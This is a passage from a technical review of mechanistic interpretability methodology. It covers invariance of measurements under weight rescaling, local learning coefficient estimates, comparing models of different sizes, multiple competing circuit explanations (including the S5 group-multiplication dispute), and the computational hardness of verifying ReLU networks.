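where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the input. Suppose the unit with weights 10 and 0.1 has its outgoing weight raised to 0.2. Its path value rises from 1 to 2, so at x = 3 the bound allows the output to change by 3, and it does change from 3 to 6. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight of the unit with weights 1 and 1 changes the output by only 0.3.

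The bound requires each weight to have the same sign in both networks. Units with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a path value of 1, but at x = 3 the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. Pruning a network meets this condition, and two runs of the network are then enough to compute the distance exactly. The theorem covers skip connections and several kinds of pooling, but not attention, so it doesn't apply to language models.

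### The local learning coefficient and its estimate

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) measures how quickly the low-loss region around a minimum shrinks as the loss threshold falls, instead of how large the region is. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a lower λ means a simpler network.

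With the loss (ab − 1)², the region where the loss is below a small threshold ε is a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but dividing ε by 4 halves its width at both points, so λ is 1/2 at both. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible reparameterization of the weights.

Nobody can compute this volume for a large network, so they estimate λ by sampling. The sampler moves randomly through nearby weights, favouring low loss, while a pull of strength γ keeps it close to the trained weights w\*. The estimate is

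λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*)

where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/ln n.

The pull depends on ordinary distance between weights, which rescaling changes. For the single ReLU unit, a quadratic approximation of the loss gives λ̂ ≈ nβS/(2nβS + γ), where S = a² + b². With about 650 examples, nβ is 100. If γ is also 100, the estimate is 0.40 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), although the true value is 0.5 at both points. If γ is 1, the estimate is about 0.50 at both. The estimate therefore loses the definition's invariance to rescaling when the pull is strong compared with the data.

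Lau and colleagues tested the invariance by rescaling two layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant within statistical error. However, they used the known rescaling factor to adjust the sampler's steps in each layer by hand, because the ordinary sampler would have needed impractically small steps. In practice the factor is unknown, so the sampler would have to learn the adjustment. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports the same kind of test and concludes that the estimate appears invariant, but one hand-tuned case is not enough to establish this.

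The settings still have to be chosen carefully. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) chose the step size, nβ and γ by trying many values, and leaves how best to tune them to future work. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested whether several samplers ranked linear networks with known coefficients correctly, and suggests that the best sampler may depend on the size of the problem.

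### Units of activations

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by 10 doesn't change the angles between them, and if the next layer normalises its input, the network's output doesn't change either. In that case, it is safe to use a measurement that doesn't depend on the scale. For example, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled every activation to length 1 before training their autoencoders. They also divided the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the average activation, so that the units cancel.

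Rescaling each dimension of the activations separately is riskier because it can change the angles between them. The activations (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular, but dividing the second dimension by 4 gives them a cosine similarity of 0.87. Researchers rescale in this way when they standardise activations to deal with outlier dimensions. Unless the next layer's weights change to compensate, the standardised activations are no longer the ones the network uses, so a result that appears only after standardising needs separate support.

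### The level of loss

Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry's Koan*, argues that researchers can interpret a network only at a given level of precision. Counts of three- and four-word sequences account for almost all of the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a large Llama model, but nobody would call them an explanation of Llama. An explanation of all of the loss would have to include each memorised quotation and accident of training.

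As a compromise, Vaintrob proposes a "natural scale", the gap in loss between the model under study and a much stronger one. Suppose an untrained model has a loss of 11, the model under study 2.5 and the stronger model 2.2. An explanation with a loss of 2.8 retains 96% of the reduction in loss from training, but its error of 0.3 is as large as the gap between the two trained models.

To run an experiment at a chosen loss, Vaintrob would sample weights near the trained ones that have that loss, using the kind of sampler used for the local learning coefficient. This should remove mechanisms that store a lot of information but improve the loss very little, such as memorised examples. A researcher can then check which findings still hold. Vaintrob acknowledges that fine-tuning changes the loss unpredictably, that some models can lower it just by making their outputs more confident, and that a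 better scale may exist. The method also depends on the units of the weights, because the sampler does.

Destroying most of a large model's structure can raise its loss only slightly, because common patterns account for most of the loss and a small part of the model may be enough to predict them. The same rise in loss may therefore mean much more damage in a large model than in a small one.

Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The usual score compares the resulting rise in loss with the rise from setting all the activations to zero. By that score, the reconstructions preserved 98.2% of performance, but the loss was that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

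To convert a loss into compute, a researcher needs a curve showing how loss falls as training compute increases. Suppose this curve is

L = 1.5 + 0.5 × C^−0.1

where C is the share of the original model's compute. The original model has C = 1 and a loss of 2. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 12, then:

| Loss with reconstruction | Usual score | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
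| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.13 | 98.7% | 10% |
| 2.29 | 97.1% | 1% |

The usual score also depends on the choice of baseline. If a milder ablation raised the loss to only 4, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.13 would score 93.5%, although nothing about the autoencoder had changed.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar conversion for a method that splits a model's weights into simple components. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With all the main components active, the decomposed version recovered about 82% of the training compute. With some of them switched off, its loss was as high as 3.02. The 82% isn't directly comparable with the 10% for GPT-4, because it is the share of the original model's training compute used by the time its loss matched the decomposed version's. Gao and colleagues instead use the compute a separate model would need to reach the same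 loss. This would probably be less, since a separate model could be smaller and finish its training.

The conversion gives a better sense of the damage, but a model with 10% of the compute doesn't necessarily have 10% of the mechanisms. A high score doesn't guarantee an explanation either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one active feature for each, without revealing any structure.

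### Comparing models of different sizes

Scores can rise with a model's size even when nothing else changes. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, even across image and language models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which size inflates the evidence for this convergence.

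Changing the width of two unrelated networks must not change their similarity score. But centred kernel alignment, a common score, is about d/n for unrelated representations with d equally varying dimensions and n inputs, when d is much smaller than n. With 40,000 inputs, that is 0.01 for a width of 400 and 0.1 for a width of 4,000. Another score is the average fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two networks share. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, which is 0.00025 for k = 10 and the same number of inputs.

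Depth also inflates scores because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by repeatedly shuffling the inputs of one network, so that its activations no longer correspond to the other's, and recomputing the score each time. If the original comparison searched over layers, they repeat the search for every shuffle. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall similarity scores disappeared. Image and language models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, though not on the distances between them. As with a probe tested against shuffled labels, a score above the shuffled baseline doesn't show that training caused the agreement.

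Subtracting the chance level sets only the bottom of the scale. Suppose an instrument scores 0.1 on a null and 0.9 on a positive control in a small model, but 0.4 and 0.8 in a large one. A score of 0.6 is then 63% of the way from the null to the positive control in the small model and 50% in the large one. To compare scores across models, a researcher needs a null and a positive control in each model, and preferably controls of intermediate strength, because the scale may not be even between the two ends.

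Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2* requires a direct test of transfer. For example, a classifier that learned to recognise circuit components from the weights of GPT-2 small should also do better than chance on Pythia-160M or GPT-2 Medium. Passing this test shows that the classifier detects something the models share, but not that equal scores mean equal amounts of it. The criterion also requires scores to be stable across types of prompt, and a difference with p above 0.05 passes. A study could therefore pass because it used too few prompts to detect a difference.

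The same reconstruction error can mean different things for models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features held fixed, larger models need autoencoders with more total features to reach the same error. Using one autoencoder size for every model would therefore make the larger models look less interpretable.

### Which measurements need to be invariant

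A measurement that stayed the same under every function-preserving change could depend only on the network's inputs and outputs. It would give the same score to networks A and B, which compute |x| by different mechanisms, so it could never support a structural claim. Path values distinguish the two networks, because they are 1 and −1 in A but 2 and −1 in B.

Researchers therefore have to decide which changes are irrelevant, and they can use interventions to do so. Setting the ReLU unit's activation to zero, or to its value on another input, has the same effect on the output whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. The same interventions have different effects in A and B. This suggests that a measurement used to support a claim about mechanism should stay the same under rescaling but differ between A and B. Adding 1 to the unit's activation, however, changes the output by 1 with the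 first pair of weights and by 0.1 with the second, so steering strengths need a unit of measurement even though ablations don't.

For claims about training, however, the scale of the weights can be evidence. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient of the loss never points along a direction that leaves the loss unchanged. In a small attention model, the measured share of the gradient along such directions was 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, compared with 0.35 for random numbers. Training the ReLU unit in very small steps therefore keeps a² − b² at its initial value. This difference is evidence of the unit's initialisation, unless another influence, such as a penalty on large weights, has changed it.

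Scale also affects further training. One small gradient step changes the product ab about 50 times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), so curvature is useful for choosing a learning rate even though it is a poor measure of generalisation. Requiring every measurement to be invariant would rule out such uses. The requirement is reasonable when the claim is about what the network computes, and α fails it. α can still be used to support a claim that a layer is undertrained, but this also requires evidence from layers with known training histories.

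Researchers could test much of this without training anything. They could randomly rescale the units of a published model without changing its function, then report how much each measurement changes. They could do the same for attention by applying random invertible matrices to the query and key weights and to the value and output weights. These altered copies would also show whether a transformer's estimated learning coefficient stays constant when the sampler receives no information about how the weights were changed.

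A harder test would show whether raw scale contains useful information about generalisation. Researchers would train many networks with different initialisations, optimisers and penalties on large weights. They would then calculate α for the original weights and again after rescaling every unit to a standard form, such as an incoming weight vector of length 1. If only the original α predicts accuracy, and only among networks with the same training recipe, it probably just reflects the recipe. If the standardised α also predicts accuracy under recipes not used to choose the good range, the spectrum contains information about generalisation that doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled.

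## Whether the evidence can single out one structure

Even a measurement that is linear, unaffected by rescaling and far above its null can fit several incompatible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, here called P and Q, each copy an input x that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit holds 1. A researcher proposes a circuit and tests it by setting every unit outside it to 0. At x = 1, the outputs are:

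| Intervention | Full network | Circuit {P} | Circuit {Q} | Circuit {P, Q} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set P to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set Q to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three circuits match the network on both inputs, so more data of this kind can't distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because it leaves a tie between {P} and {Q} and discards the only candidate that predicts both interventions.

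### Identifiability and equivalence

An explanation is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would rule out every competing explanation. In the example, inputs and outputs don't identify the circuit, but interventions on single units do.

Data may also identify something only up to a certain kind of change. For example, a ReLU unit's behaviour identifies its weights only up to rescaling. Suppose the two units of one layer receive the values x and y. A layer that receives y and x is equivalent to it up to permutation, and one that receives 2x and 5y is equivalent up to scaling. A layer that receives x + y and x − y is equivalent only up to a linear map, which is a much looser match because neither of its units corresponds to a single unit in the first layer.

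Having many explanations of one network is a different problem from having many networks that perform equally well. Statisticians call the second case the Rashomon effect. For a given class of models, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within ε of the lowest possible. If the lowest error is 2% and ε is 0.5%, the set contains all models with an error of at most 2.5%. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in science, points out that choosing a different class of models can shrink this set. But if the kind of data being collected can't identify a mechanism, even an infinite amount of it won't help.

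### An exhaustive search

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria leave only one explanation of a network. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible sub-network by itself and keeping the 85 that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its units as logic gates such that each gate's value followed from the gates before it. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

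They also worked in the other direction, starting from two logic formulas for XOR and looking for units that could correspond to their intermediate steps. The criterion was stricter here, because every interchange intervention had to have the effect the formula predicted. Even so, 159 mappings passed, including some for each formula.

A second XOR network shows where the extra readings come from. The activation of one of its first-layer units falls as the number of ones in the input rises. If activations above −0.003 count as "true", the unit computes NAND, which is true unless both inputs are 1. If the cut-off is 0.321, it computes NOR, which is true only if both inputs are 0. A variable with three values could avoid this choice by describing the unit as counting ones, but the search allowed only true and false. Both NAND and NOR fit the activations, but in every mapping that passed the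 intervention tests and included this unit, it stood for NOR or its negation.

The counts also depend on which explanations a researcher treats as equivalent. In this network, 4 of the 56 candidate formulas had mappings that passed. All four combine "both inputs are 1" with "at least one input is 1". Two are the same formula with some true and false labels swapped, and the other two add a redundant step. A researcher who ignored these differences would count one algorithm, but its location would still be ambiguous because two units carry the same information, as P and Q do. The search also didn't require minimal circuits, so some of the 85 may differ only in parts that do nothing.

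When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with formulas. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

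### Several circuits in language models

Nobody can search a language model this way, but there is some evidence that language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one task. The argument relies on the number of possible circuits. Suppose 20 components each add between 0 and 1 to the score of the right answer. They form about a million subsets, with totals between 0 and 20. Dividing this range into 2,000 steps of 0.01 puts over 500 subsets in each step on average. Many subsets therefore have nearly the same total, and they also produce the same output if the right answer wins by a clear margin.

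Experiments have produced different results on how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input text but not the task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The resulting circuits differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

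### Two accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have also disagreed about a real mechanism in small networks that combine two permutations (reorderings) of five objects into one. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S₅. The networks have one hidden layer, typically with 128 ReLU units.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Each permutation g can be represented by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

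tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

In the network studied most closely, two representations accounted for nearly all the variance in the input weights, and their scores explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the part of the hidden activations that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts for ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect.

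Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They noticed that units respond identically to whole sets of permutations, called cosets, such as all the permutations that put object 1 in position 5. For each unit, they compared the variance within cosets with the overall variance. Over 99.2% of the units varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them.

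In a typical unit, each of the two input permutations contributes a number, and the two numbers cancel when the combined permutation is in a particular coset. So if the unit is active, the combined permutation does not put a certain object in a certain position. The 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify the answer.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account with interventions on 128 networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they flipped the sign of both numbers that each neuron adds, but fell to 0% when they flipped only one. Replacing relu with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. The coset account explains this, since relu outputs zero when the sum is negative and so misses that the numbers failed to cancel. The matrix account doesn't predict it. They also proved that counting shared cosets gives scores that correlate with the matrix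 scores, so the correlation that Chughtai and colleagues had measured was evidence for both accounts.

### How a third paper reconciled them

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier papers described individual units correctly but did not work out how the units combine. In the most common case, the matrices shuffle five equally spaced points in four dimensions, just as the permutations shuffle five objects. Each unit compares two of the shuffled points along a fixed direction, and a complete circuit has at least one unit for every pair of points. The paper also proved that a unit's input weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions.

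The new account also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The common one shuffles 5 points and needs 25 units, while the rarer one shuffles at least 10 points and needs 100 units.

To test the accounts, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues turned them into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks. With the new account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, taking about a third as long as checking every input. With the coset account, they could not prove an accuracy above 0% for any network. They warn that this is weak evidence against the coset account, because their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

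The new account gave a bound near zero for about half of the networks. Many of these worked differently, for example by leaving out some pairs of points. But all 100 networks fit both earlier descriptions of single units, so those descriptions can't distinguish the networks that follow the new account from those that don't. The interventions had a similar weakness, because when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the effects were in the same direction as before.

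Both of the disputed descriptions were therefore incomplete. More detailed measurements resolved the dispute for about half of the networks, which suggests that evidence sometimes seems to fit more than one structure because the measurements stopped too early.

### Auditing rival claims

Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for auditing, since both papers had passed peer review. They propose a public platform where researchers could attach replications, negative results and objections to individual claims. Software would record the assumptions and evidence behind each claim and warn readers if one of them failed. For example, the claim that a network multiplies matrices depends on the claim that its hidden units compute ρ(ab). The failed replication by Stander and colleagues would have appeared next to it.

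The platform depends on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues have not yet tested whether enough people would take part. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. An audit could have shown that the correlation supported both accounts, but someone would still have had to design an experiment to tell them apart.

### When networks must converge

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that hard tasks have few good solutions, so networks that solve them should end up alike. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one set of activations into the other. Strong alignment requires individual units to match, up to permutation and scaling.

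Their first theorem gives conditions under which weak alignment implies strong alignment. Suppose the relu units of one network receive x and y, and those of another receive x + y and x − y. Before the relu, a linear map converts one pair into the other. After the relu, the first pair has kinks along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, and the second has them along x = −y and x = y. A linear map can't remove these kinks, so if the next layers depend on them, those layers will not be weakly aligned. If two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, at least a fraction m/d of their units must therefore match, where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of units the task needs. For example, if a task needs at least 384 of 512 units, at least 75% of them must match.

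According to the second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, strong alignment spreads backwards through the earlier layers. In transformers, the results for single units hold inside feed-forward layers, and a similar result holds for whole attention heads. In the residual stream, only weak alignment spreads.

The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- inputs fall on both sides of each counted unit's kink, and the next layer uses the unit;
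- for the second theorem, the layers are minimal, meaning that they contain no redundant units;
- training doesn't favour a set of exceptional weights, which random weights would almost never hit;
- for approximate alignment in the second theorem, small differences in a later layer must not correspond to very large ones in an earlier layer.

Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks are minimal. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in many of them, partly because larger language models keep improving. But that improvement only shows that extra capacity is useful, and a larger model can still contain redundant units. The group networks were not minimal. Stander and colleagues removed units that fit the coset pattern less closely, and median accuracy was still 100% after the median network had lost 42 of its 128 units. Networks from different training runs also learned different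 representations. A network can therefore solve an exact mathematical task perfectly without meeting the theorems' assumptions, though this doesn't refute the theorems themselves.

Convergence between networks also doesn't guarantee a unique explanation of each one. Two identical copies of the network with P and Q align perfectly, but the same three circuits fit each copy. Minimality would help more directly, because a network without spare units contains fewer sub-networks that work by themselves. Consistent with this, Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates.

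### Report every survivor or choose one

If several explanations survive, a researcher can report all of them and draw only the conclusions they share. All four surviving formulas for the second XOR network use "both inputs are 1" and "at least one input is 1", so the conclusion that the network uses both holds whichever of the four is right. For larger models, *Explanation Multiplicity* suggests repeating the analysis under each defensible choice and seeing which components remain. The shared conclusions can still all be wrong if the true explanation was never among the candidates.

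Even all the explanations of one network, taken together, also reveal little about other networks. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well on a task. It proposes restricting that set during training so that fewer internal structures are possible.

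The alternative is to add a criterion, such as simplicity, to select one explanation. Simplicity failed to do this for P and Q, and Méloux and colleagues report that it could not do so in their experiments either. They ask why a researcher should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

A better criterion is whether an explanation predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to find it, because each new intervention can rule out candidates. This test separated the three circuits in the first example, but the interventions on the group networks showed that it has limits, so researchers should choose interventions for which the rival explanations predict different results. Some rivals may predict the same result for every possible experiment, as two standard formulations of classical mechanics do. From a pragmatic standpoint, the choice between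 such rivals doesn't matter.

### Axioms for an interpretation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a stricter set of tests. The researcher divides the network into a chain of components and writes a readable program with the same number of steps. One function, α, translates activations into the program's symbols, and another, γ, translates symbols back into activations. Four axioms must then hold for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

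| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | After any number of steps, the program's symbols match those that α reads from the network |
| Component equivalence | Each step gives matching symbols when it starts from symbols read from the network |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's output stays the same when the program replaces all components up to any point |
| Component replaceability | The output stays the same when one step of the program replaces one component |

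The prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 20%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known study of modular addition provided the kind of evidence the two component axioms require, but not the kind the prefix axioms require.

Testing the axioms takes little effort. If 1,000 random inputs produce no violation, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0 to about 0.4%. Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to a small transformer that decides whether any of the 32 ways to assign true or false to five variables satisfies a list of ten conditions. They concluded that its first block reads the conditions and its second tries out possible assignments.

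They consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and the axioms don't guarantee a unique interpretation. Two XOR formulas that differ only in swapped labels would pass or fail together, because α and γ can swap the labels back. For the network with P and Q, a program whose middle step holds x passes all four tests if γ sets both units to x, whether α reads P or Q. The program is correct, but the tests never give P and Q different values, so they can't show that either unit is enough.

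### What would settle it

Researchers could repeat the exhaustive search with stricter criteria. They would intervene on every unit and every pair of units, allow variables with more than two values, and treat explanations that differ only in labels or idle parts as the same. If one explanation usually remained, the huge counts would be due mostly to weak tests. If many remained, researchers would need either a new kind of evidence or a reason to treat them as equivalent.

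The group task would be a good test of convergence, because the smallest complete circuit for the common representation needs 25 units. Researchers could train many networks at widths from 128 down to about 25 and compare their units. If the theory describes trained networks, the networks that learn the task should become more alike as they have fewer spare units.

For larger models, supporters of rival explanations could agree on interventions for which their predictions differ, and publish those predictions before anyone runs the experiment. A result that contradicted all the predictions would also be useful, because it would show that none of the explanations was correct.

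## Which certificates can be obtained for large models

Méloux and colleagues could exhaustively search a network with six hidden units. In a large model, what a researcher can certify depends on how many cases the claim covers. The researcher might claim, from easiest to hardest to certify, that a property is present, that a given set of components is sufficient for a behaviour, that nothing else contributes to that behaviour, or that a property holds on all inputs.

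### Why absence is harder than presence

A single positive finding can establish that a property is present. If a probe predicts sentiment from one layer clearly more accurately than the same probe does on random networks, the property is present regardless of what the other layers do. Each experiment takes more compute in a larger model, but the researcher doesn't need to run more of them.

Showing sufficiency takes more tests, but their number depends on the inputs, not on the size of the model. Suppose a researcher replaces all the activations outside a proposed circuit on 300 random inputs, and the model answers correctly every time. The circuit's failure rate on such inputs is then below 1% with 95% confidence, whether the model has 144 attention heads or 1,000. He and colleagues have used their stopping rule, which bounds the chance of asserting a false claim, on models with up to 7.6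 billion weights.

By contrast, the claim that nothing else contributes covers every combination of the remaining components, and each extra component doubles their number.

| Heads | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 91 | 16,384 |
| 144 | 10,296 | 2<sup>144</sup>, about 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2<sup>1000</sup>, about 10<sup>301</sup> |

At one second per test, testing every subset of 14 heads takes under five hours, but no computer could ever test every subset of 1,000 heads. Random sampling helps only a little. If 3,000 random subsets include no exception, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all subsets are exceptions, but 0.1% of 2<sup>1000</sup> is still about 10<sup>298</sup> subsets.

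Far fewer tests are needed if the effect of removing several heads is the sum of their separate effects. In a model with 1,000 heads, 1,000 single ablations would then determine the effect of removing any subset. If heads interact only in pairs, about half a million tests are enough. But it is hard to show that no larger group interacts, which is itself a claim of absence. A researcher could instead certify a narrower claim, such as that removing any one or two heads outside the circuit changes the answer on fewer than 1% of inputs.

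Developers who say that a model has unlearned something are claiming that the knowledge is absent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods lowered the models' scores on test questions but appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Removal is hard to confirm partly because making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, as the companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), reports. If someone switches off a few neurons and the fact survives, or disappears for one wording of the question, that is weak evidence either way.

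### Claims about all inputs

The hardest claims to prove concern every input in some region, for example that a network's output never exceeds a limit. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a claim from the weights. Once we know which ReLU units are active, the network is a linear function and its maximum is easy to find. But if 30 units can each be active or inactive within the region, there may be about a billion combinations, and with 1,000 units there may be as many as 2^1,000.

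Verifiers avoid much of this work by using bounds. Network A from the first section, relu(x) + relu(−x), returns |x|, so its output is at most 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds the two units separately finds that each is at most 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output is at most 1.5. Splitting the region at x = 0 lowers the bound to 1, because only one unit is active on each side. Bounding the terms of network B, 2relu(x) − x, separately over the whole region gives 3 instead of 2. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in how easy they are to certify.

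*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a verifier. A sound verifier never approves a network that breaks the limit, and a complete one always reaches a decision. Verifiers that rely only on bounds are sound but may be inconclusive. They work on large networks because they need a fixed number of passes through the weights. Complete verifiers keep splitting the region until they have an answer.

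### What the hardness results establish

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that complete verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A verifier whose worst-case running time grew only polynomially with the size of such networks would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

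One of these is 3-SAT. It asks whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables (or their negations) to be true. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns such a list into a network with four ReLU units per condition. With m conditions, the network's maximum output is exactly

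(m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of conditions that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. For example, with 100 conditions the maximum is 33.3 if some assignment satisfies them all, and at most 30 if every assignment fails at least ten. A verifier that could tell whether the output ever exceeds 31.7 would therefore distinguish these two cases, which is known to be NP-hard.

Soltanalian adds a little random noise to every weight to test whether such networks are hard to verify only because their weights are so exact. Verification stays hard, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems quickly. The noise almost never changes the correct answer, because the gap between the two cases and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to m.

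Other results relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2<sup>cn</sup> for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

2<sup>O(n log log n / √(log n))</sup>

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that results derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) have lost their support but are not necessarily false.

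One such result concerns networks with few inputs. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units has up to about n<sup>d</sup> linear pieces, so a verifier can check them all in roughly that time. With 1,000 units, that is a billion pieces for three inputs and 10<sup>30</sup> for ten. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, used ETH to show that no algorithm could do much better. They also proved that verification is NP-hard and W[1]-hard. W[1]-hardness makes it unlikely that the exponent can stay fixed as the number of inputs grows. Neither hardness proof uses ETH, although ETH used to be a reason to believe the assumption behind that conclusion about the exponent.

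Gokavarapu and colleagues claim that any complete verifier must take exponential time in the worst case, without assuming anything like ETH. They describe a network with 2<sup>s</sup> linear pieces and argue that a verifier that has inspected fewer than half of them could have missed one where the output is too high. But they raise the output on the missed piece by shifting a threshold that applies to the whole network, which would change the inspected pieces too. Their argument also covers only verifiers that check the pieces one by one, but a verifier can use a single bound to cover many at once. A proof for all verifiers would imply that P ≠ NP, which is unproven.

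| Result | Assumption | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete verification is hard with one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| It stays hard with random noise on the weights | NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithm | Stands |
| It is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | None for the proof; its force depends on FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands, but ETH no longer supports that assumption |
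| Checking all n<sup>d</sup> pieces is close to the best possible | ETH | Unsupported |
| Every complete verifier takes exponential time | None | Not established |

The refutation doesn't provide a practical verifier either. For a million variables, the exponent is still about 97% of n if we ignore the constant in the exponent and use base-2 logarithms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the methods that practical SAT solvers use. Fortnow also notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT would probably add too many as well.

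The hard cases are networks built to encode logic puzzles, so they don't show that trained networks are hard to verify, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained ones. Practical SAT solvers often succeed on large problems even though 3-SAT is NP-hard, and verifiers have improved steadily in competitions, though difficulty varies widely between benchmarks. But nobody has proved that training produces networks that are easy to verify, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

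### Are the neurons already readable?

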